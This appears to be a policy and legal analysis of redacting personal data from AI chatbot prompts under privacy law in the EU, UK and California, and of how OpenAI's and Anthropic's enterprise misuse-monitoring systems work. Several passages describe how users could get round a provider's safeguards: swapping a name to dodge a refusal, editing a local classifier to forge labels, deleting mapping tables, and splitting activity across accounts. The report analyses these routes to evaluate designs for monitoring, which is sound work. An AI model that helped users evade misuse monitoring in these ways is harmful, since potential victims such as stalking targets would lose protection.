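| Redacted text from a business app, with no user identifier | Perhaps not, if nothing else in the text identifies anyone |
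| Tokens made with a secret key that only the user has | It depends on the surrounding text, and becomes more likely as facts build up |
| Tokens made with no key, or with a key everyone shares | Very likely, because the provider can test names until one matches |

A provider could rarely assume that a whole collection of redacted prompts falls outside the GDPR. Even a good redaction tool misses some personal details, and the provider can't tell which prompts contain them without searching, so it would have to protect all the prompts as personal data.

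The regulators' guidance predates the judgment and is stricter. In January 2025 the EDPB adopted guidelines under which pseudonymised data remains personal data if someone could use additional information to link it to a person, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). On that view, the mapping table on the tenant's laptop might be enough to make the letter personal data about Keele for OpenAI too. The EDPB has been reconsidering since the judgment. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* reports that it consulted 115 participants in December 2025 and was still working on the guidelines when it published their comments in February 2026.

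In July 2026 the Board also published draft guidelines on anonymisation for consultation. The previous EU-level guidance dated from 2014, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Until the Board finishes both sets of guidelines, a cautious provider would treat redacted prompts as personal data.

### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that postponed duties under the AI Act is in force, but the GDPR part is not. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position, probably in February 2027, before the two sides can negotiate.

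Reports disagree about what the member states did to the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing one after regulators warned that the Commission's version would narrow it significantly. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the agreed definition as relative, so the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that both can be right because the wording of the definition stays the same, but a new Article 25a on pseudonymisation brings back part of what the Commission wanted.

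If Article 25a became law, pseudonymised data wouldn't be personal data for a third party that can't identify the person. It would become personal data again if that third party passed it to someone who can. Processors would always remain under the GDPR, so a provider that received the charity's redacted letters as its processor would have to follow it even if it couldn't identify any of the tenants. The provider might escape those rules if it kept the letters for its own monitoring, which would be odd, because the charity has the least control over that use. The article would make little difference to OpenAI's handling of its own account holders' data, because OpenAI knows who they are.

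The member states' text also contains an Article 88bis, which would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that this would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), supports the narrower reading. Under it, a company could not rely on legitimate interests where a person's rights override them, particularly if that person is a child. The draft also counted a benefit to society, such as safe outputs, in the company's favour. A provider could cite that to defend monitoring, but it would still have to show that it needs the names.

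The proposal would do little for sensitive details in prompts. It includes an exception for sensitive data that ends up in an AI system by accident, but the June draft excluded data that people provide while using the system, so the exception would not cover the daughter's asthma.

### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made one kind of monitoring easier to justify by creating a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing and detecting crime, responding to emergencies, and safeguarding children and adults at risk. An organisation that relies on one of these doesn't have to weigh its interest against those of the person whose data it uses, because Parliament has already decided how to balance them.

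A provider could use the crime category to justify looking for the messages about Dana Whitlock. It could use the safeguarding category if a prompt were about grooming a 14-year-old. Dana probably wouldn't count as an adult at risk, because that category is for people who need care or support and can't protect themselves. The provider would still need to apply the ordinary test when looking for breaches of its rules that aren't crimes, such as writing a cruel poem.

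The data must still be necessary, and the ICO's rule is still to identify the minimum needed for the purpose and hold "that much information, but no more". The UK change therefore removes the last step of the test but keeps the one that matters most for names. The UK version of Article 5, in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as amended, also makes clear that purpose limitation covers data collected "from the data subject or otherwise", which would include Keele's name, since it came from his tenant.

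The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to use health or criminal data without consent to prevent or detect unlawful acts, if asking for consent would defeat the purpose and there is a substantial public interest. This exception for sensitive data fits monitoring better than anything in the GDPR itself.

The California Consumer Privacy Act sets a similar limit, although it doesn't require a business to have a legal basis for collecting personal information. The business's collection, use and storage of that information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what the consumer would reasonably expect, the minimum information needed, the harm that could result and the safeguards the business has added. The law covers only larger for-profit businesses and some that trade in data, so it would apply to OpenAI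 but not to the housing charity.

The exceptions for security are broad. Consumers can normally ask a business to delete information it collected from them, but the business may refuse if it needs the information for "security and integrity". This includes resisting fraud and other illegal acts, helping to prosecute those responsible, and protecting people's physical safety. A provider could therefore refuse if Dana's former partner asked it to delete his flagged prompts about her. Even then, its use of them must be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

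California also has a rule much like Article 11. A business doesn't have to re-identify information, or keep it in a form that identifies people, just to answer their requests.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the data be necessary? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and proportionate |
| Must the provider weigh people's interests? | Yes | Not for crime, emergencies or safeguarding | As part of proportionality |
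| Must it identify people just to answer their requests? | No | No | No |

### Can a provider insist on real names?

None of these privacy laws forbids users from redacting their prompts, and minimisation tends to favour it. Under the GDPR, a company that requires people to provide certain data has to tell them so and explain what happens if they refuse. A provider that wanted real names in prompts would therefore have to announce the rule and justify it as necessary.

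Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms appear to require users to give real personal details in their prompts. OpenAI requires accurate information when someone registers an account, but that doesn't cover what they later write in prompts, such as details about their landlord. If anything, the providers encourage redaction.

OpenAI's terms have long forbidden users to bypass its safety measures, which could prohibit some redaction. A man who learns that ChatGPT refuses questions about his former partner and replaces her name to get an answer is arguably bypassing those measures, while a tenant who hides a landlord's name for privacy is not. The software does the same thing in both cases, so the provider would have to judge the user's intention from the rest of the conversation. Other rules may also limit what an organisation can do, such as a requirement to preserve a mapping table as evidence.

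### The argument for keeping names

A provider could make a serious case for storing names from every chat, because some victims can't be protected without them. Neither the question about Dana's gym nor the one about her bus looks dangerous enough to flag, and if the provider deletes her name from the first chat before the second arrives, it can't connect the two. Keeping names only in flagged chats doesn't solve this, because the first chat wasn't flagged.

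The possible harms are also very unequal. Dana could be injured or killed, while Martin Keele's name might spend 30 days on a server where only a few approved staff can open it, and in most cases nobody would. On this view, deleting names leaves a few people exposed to grave harm in order to protect many from a small risk. Minimisation requires adequate data as well as limited data, and a reviewer who can't tell whom a prompt is about may ban the wrong person.

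### The argument against keeping them

The reply begins with numbers. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is abusive and that 2% of the abusive ones involve stalking. These are the same invented figures as in earlier examples. The provider would then store the names from 500,000 conversations for each one that involved stalking:

10,000 ÷ 0.02 = 500,000

Most of those names would belong to people who have no account and don't know that the provider has their names. Many would appear next to details of illnesses, debts and divorces. The risk to each person is small, but one breach could expose all of them. Limiting which staff can read the data wouldn't help much if a hacker copied the whole store.

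The benefit of storing names is also uncertain, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown how often a stored name led it to a stalker. A stalker who worries about detection can install a redaction tool or type "my ex" instead of a name, so stored names would mostly help the provider catch careless stalkers. The provider would have to show that there are enough of them to justify the storage.

The necessity test also covers less intrusive means, and a provider has several. It can scan the full text as it arrives, keep names in flagged chats, and remove them from the rest. That would miss some slow, low-key stalking. The legal answer depends on how much it would miss, which the provider has to prove.

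The present evidence favours keeping names in flagged chats but not in unflagged ones. Evidence that stored names often expose stalkers could justify keeping them in unflagged chats too. The tenant still wouldn't have to give Martin Keele's name to a chatbot company, because a lawful reason to keep data that someone sends doesn't give the company a right to demand it.

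## Which arrangements keep both redaction and monitoring?

If a provider keeps names only in flagged chats, it will miss some misuse that builds up slowly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both designed systems that compare a business customer's requests over time without showing the text to their own staff. These systems restrict who can read the names but don't remove them. Other arrangements redact the prompts and try to give the provider back some of the information it loses.

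### The dispute over 30-day storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping all prompts and answers for these models for 30 days. Business customers with zero data retention had to give it up wherever their staff could use the new models, but they could keep it for older models. Anthropic's original notice, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, referred customers to a white paper on how the company would protect the stored text.

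The rule was awkward for companies that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* objected that customers could use the new models only if they let their data leave AWS's security boundary. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now stores the text itself, does any human review and doesn't share the text with the model's developer.

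In an August risk report, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would detect such attacks while customers kept zero data retention. The Wall Street Journal described this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

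The two companies agreed about the problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could come from an honest researcher, but together they might reveal a planned attack.

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes it as a response to complaints. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

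Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this mainly to a customer's internal applications and says that classifiers still check requests as they arrive. Anthropic thus exempted these customers for some months from the storage it had called essential in August. It may have judged them unlikely to misuse the models or feared losing them.

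*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. The temporary arrangement on Bedrock ends on 31 December, after which AWS will keep all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days.

In August OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, including Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. OpenAI had planned to start its wider roll-out and publish a technical white paper in September, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have announced the roll-out or published the paper.

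### Where the text goes in each system

Both systems divide the work between the provider's software and the customer's staff.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's in an option under development | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer |
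| What the automated check reads | Related exchanges together | A rolling window of recent traffic |
| What the provider's staff receive | The category and severity of an alert | A report from the customer |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or answers |
| Who reviews the text | The customer | The customer's security team |

Suppose an engineering firm uses OpenAI's system and one of its employees asks Houze's two questions a week apart. The existing classifiers check each exchange separately and find nothing. The firm keeps both exchanges in its own storage, and OpenAI's automated system later reads them together. If the system detects a likely attack, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and how serious it looks, and they decide whether to act against the firm's account. The staff can't open the conversations, even after a flag, but the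 firm can share them with OpenAI to appeal or explain legitimate work.

In Anthropic's system, the flag goes directly to the firm. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that the firm's security team can fetch the Safety Case from the firm's own storage or feed it into its existing security-alert software. The team then looks up the conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

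When a customer buys Claude through Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the check, and the data stays in that company's environment. Support for Microsoft's cloud is due later. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options that a firm has to turn on individually.

Anthropic's check looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. A thief with a company's access key can send requests that appear to come from the company, so a change in behaviour may be the only sign of the theft. If the company normally redacts its prompts and the thief does not, a sudden run of prompts with real names would be a clue.

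Neither company explains in its announcement whether the check can compare data stored for different business customers. If it can't, an attacker could escape it by spreading the work across several businesses. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

### Can anyone verify that staff don't read the text?

Software must decrypt the text before the automated check can read it. The customer's keys protect the stored copy, but the promise that no employee can read the text during the check depends on how the provider built the system. The Next Web pointed out in August that nobody outside OpenAI could test this claim before the white paper came out.

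Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with indirect signals for a generation (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He thinks the hard part is verifying it, and notes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

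Two techniques could make the promise easier to check. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. Remote attestation produces a signed statement of which program is running there. A customer's computer could check the statement and release its key only to a program that the customer or an auditor has approved.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such techniques can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure, but the company's August announcement mentions neither technique.

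Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the signed statement covers one exact version of a program, while a provider may want to change its classifiers every week to keep up with new attacks. Someone would have to inspect and approve each version, or customers would again have to trust the provider.

### What these systems leave to redaction

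If the housing charity sent the tenant's letter through either system without redacting it, the automated check would still process Martin Keele's name and phone number. The charity would also have to keep a copy. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* stresses that customers must store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A charity that had previously kept no chats would now hold chats that included details of debts and illnesses, which a hacker could steal.

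The charity could combine either system with redaction. Its app would replace the names before sending the letter, so the monitoring copy would contain placeholders. The app would keep the table linking placeholders to names in a separate, better protected place. If the check flagged the letter, the charity's reviewer could look up the names, which the provider would never receive.

The automated check would still receive only placeholders, so it could miss that two caseworkers were asking about the same tenant unless the app used one key across the whole charity to give each tenant the same token every time.

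Most people who redact in the browser are consumers, so they don't benefit from these arrangements. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus or Pro, and Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for consumers because it already stored their chats. For a tenant who types the letter into chatgpt.com, any arrangement has to work on their own device or inside the provider's ordinary storage.

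### Checking for misuse before redacting

A redaction tool could look for misuse before it removes anything. No browser tool appears to do this yet, so its accuracy is unknown.

Suppose Dana Whitlock's former partner tells a chatbot that she has blocked him and asks when she leaves for work. A small classifier on his laptop checks the unredacted prompt and rates it as probable stalking. The redaction tool then replaces her name and sends the provider the redacted prompt with a short label, such as "stalking, high".

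If the redaction tool keeps its mapping tables on the user's laptop, it could also count how many of his conversations mention a particular woman and report the count to the provider. The provider would learn that he had asked about the same person in nine conversations, without receiving her name or a lasting token for her. The count alone would mean little, since most people mention a partner or a manager that often, but it would matter if he had asked where she goes in all nine.

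False labels would be common. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless prompts, and an innocent user sends 100 prompts a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label in a month is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A provider would therefore need to treat a single label as weak evidence. It could wait for several labels, or for one that matched its own classifier's result.

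The former partner controls the laptop, so he could also edit the extension to label everything harmless, and the provider couldn't tell. This is tolerable if the provider uses labels only as a reason to look more closely, never to skip its own checks. A forged "harmless" label then leaves the provider no worse off than a redacted prompt with no label. The extension's check would still catch people who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it.

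The harder objection is that software people install for privacy would report on them. Apple faced a similar objection in 2021, when it planned to check photos on people's iPhones against known child abuse images before the photos reached its cloud storage. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Prompts may reveal more than photos in this respect, because a classifier for "extremism" could easily be used to detect dissent.

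A tool could avoid this problem by showing its warning only to the user. For example, it might suggest a helpline to someone who mentions suicide and send nothing to the provider. That could help the user, but it wouldn't help the provider monitor misuse. If the tool instead asked permission before sending a label, the people the provider most wanted to find would refuse.

Both objections are weaker within an organisation. Staff can't easily alter a check that runs on their employer's server, and many companies already monitor staff for leaks and fraud. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a beta feature that connects Claude Enterprise to a customer's data-loss-prevention server, which looks for confidential information leaving the organisation. The customer can first run it in a "shadow mode" that blocks nothing, which a company could use to count false alarms before turning on blocking.

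Anthropic's Inference hooks probably doesn't keep names from Anthropic, because it appears to contact the customer's server after Anthropic has received the prompt. A company that wanted both redaction and misuse monitoring would have to check the prompt for misuse and redact it before sending it to Claude.

### Disclosing the mapping table on request

In another arrangement, the user keeps the mapping table and shows the provider an entry only when it is needed. The main weakness is that a user suspected of misuse can edit or delete the table before anyone asks for it.

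Cryptography can deal with the editing. When the tool replaces a detail, it could also send the provider a code:

c = H(r, detail)

H is a hash function, and r is a long random number that the tool generates separately for each placeholder and stores in the table. Like a secret key, r prevents the provider from guessing the name by trying likely ones. If the user later reveals the name and r, the provider can recompute the code and check that it matches the one it received, since a different name would produce a different code. Because each placeholder has its own code, the tenant could reveal the address and keep Martin Keele's name private.

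This would be most useful to people whom a provider has wrongly flagged. Suppose a provider suspends someone for a cruel poem about [NAME_1] because it thinks the target is a classmate. The user could prove that the tool had replaced the prime minister's name.

It would do much less to catch a stalker. Dana's former partner could delete the table, and the code alone would reveal nothing. The code proves only that the entry hasn't changed since he sent the prompt, so he could also alter the tool to make the code from a false name.

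An independent body could solve the problem of deletion. The tool would encrypt each mapping table so that only that body could open it, and send the encrypted copy to the provider with the prompt. Police with a court order could then ask the body to decrypt one table. But the body's key would open every user's tables, so it would be a target for hackers and governments. That seems a large risk to take for evidence that a careful stalker could avoid leaving by using a modified tool.

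Users could also come under pressure to disclose names. If innocent users routinely revealed them to get their accounts back, a provider might start to treat refusal as a sign of guilt. The names also belong to other people, and Martin Keele has no say in whether his tenant reveals his name. A provider could limit the pressure by asking for a name only when a human reviewer had decided that it would change the outcome.

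### Redacting the stored copy

The provider could redact prompts itself after checking them for misuse. It would receive the tenant's letter unredacted, the model would answer it, and classifiers would check both the letter and the answer. If they flagged neither, software would remove the names and numbers before the letter went into a monitoring log. If a classifier flagged the letter, the provider would keep the original for review.

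This would protect people who have never heard of redaction tools, and it wouldn't weaken the refusal or the first automated check. It also appears practical at scale, since OpenAI has already run similar software over 20 million chats for the newspapers' lawsuit. It would suit logs of API traffic and copies of deleted chats better than a consumer's chat history, because a user like the tenant expects to reopen last month's letter and find Martin Keele's name in it.

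Plain placeholders would prevent the provider from linking a question about Dana's gym to one about her bus if neither was flagged. The provider could instead store a consistent token for Dana, made with a secret key that only the provider held, to link questions about her from any account.

If police with a warrant gave the provider Dana's name, it could compute her token and look for matching chats. A hacker who stole the logs without the key couldn't do this. But the provider could look up anyone at any time, so it would need to keep the key away from staff who use the logs. It would also need to record every search, much as Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens a stored conversation.

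The software would also miss some names. If it found 98% of them, a log with a million names would still contain 20,000 after redaction. And a court could order the provider to stop deleting the originals, as one did with ChatGPT's deleted chats in 2025.

Users would have to take all this on trust, and Groot and Coristine wanted to avoid that by redacting on the user's device. An auditor could test samples of the stored logs for names, but couldn't easily rule out another copy elsewhere.

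### How the arrangements compare

The rows on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems follow the companies' descriptions. The last four rows, and most of the last column, are inferences from how each design would work. "Identifiers" means the names and numbers in the prompts, not the account details, which a provider usually has anyway.

| Arrangement | Who sees the identifiers | Who can link activity | Who reviews flags | If the user or customer is the wrongdoer |
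|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day storage | The provider's software, and a few staff after a flag | The provider | The provider, or the cloud company | Little fails, because the provider has the text |
| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's software and the customer | OpenAI's software | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer can withhold the text, so OpenAI has to act on a category alone |
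| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The automated check and the customer | The automated check | The customer | The customer can ignore a flag or report it falsely |
| Misuse check before redaction | The user's device | The device, and the provider for each account | The provider, from redacted text | The user can remove the check or forge its labels |
| Mapping table disclosed on request | The user, until disclosure | The provider, for each account | The provider, from redacted text | The user can delete the table or refuse |
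| Consistent tokens | Whoever runs the redaction tool | The provider, among users who share a key | The provider, from redacted text | The user can change the key or avoid the tool |
| Redaction at storage | The provider's software, and staff after a flag | The provider, for each account, or more widely with tokens | The provider | Unflagged chats lose their names, but the user can't tamper with the process |

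The arrangements that best keep names from the provider rely most on the honesty of whoever holds those names. Having the provider redact names when it stores prompts relies least on the user's honesty, but the provider must first receive every name.

### Should customers police themselves?

Sending alerts to the customer is risky because the customer may be responsible for the misuse. Anthropic investigated a China-based dating-app studio that had told Claude to pose as real people. If only the studio had received the alerts, its security team would have had to investigate the company's own business model.

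Anthropic limits this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations and still using classifiers to check each request as it arrives. It can also suspend customers who break its rules, and withdraw the temporary zero-retention arrangement in response to misuse. A large bank has good reasons to find an employee or intruder using Claude to attack someone, because the bank might be the victim or be liable. The incentives are much worse when the misuse makes the customer money.

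OpenAI's design is somewhat better protected against a dishonest customer, because its staff learn the category and severity of an alert and can act without the customer's agreement. But if an alert indicates serious fraud and the customer says it was testing its own fraud detector, OpenAI can't read the conversation to check. It would have to accept the explanation, suspend a possibly innocent business, or require the customer to share the text to keep its access. If OpenAI regularly chose the last option, sharing would not really be voluntary.

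The difficulty for honest customers is the work of investigating misuse. According to CBINEWS, Gogia argued that zero data retention shifts the burden of forensic investigation to the customer rather than removing it. He described the dispute in August as being about where the evidence should be. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and the customer to keep the case material. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's position. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that they now need staff to review the alerts.

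Large banks already have people for this, and some of their information is so restricted that only their own cleared staff may read it. The housing charity has no one to do this work. If its app handled 20,000 conversations a month and the check wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, reviewing the 100 false alarms at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. These figures are invented, and neither company has published a false-positive rate. A charity that can't spare the hours would probably leave alerts unread. It might do better to let the provider review redacted text, with the charity looking up a name only when the provider asks.

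The same approach could work for consumers who redact in the browser. The provider's staff would review the redacted chat, and a tenant could reveal a name to correct a mistake. Dana's former partner would reveal nothing, so the provider would have only his account details and redacted questions to decide whether to suspend him or report him to the police.
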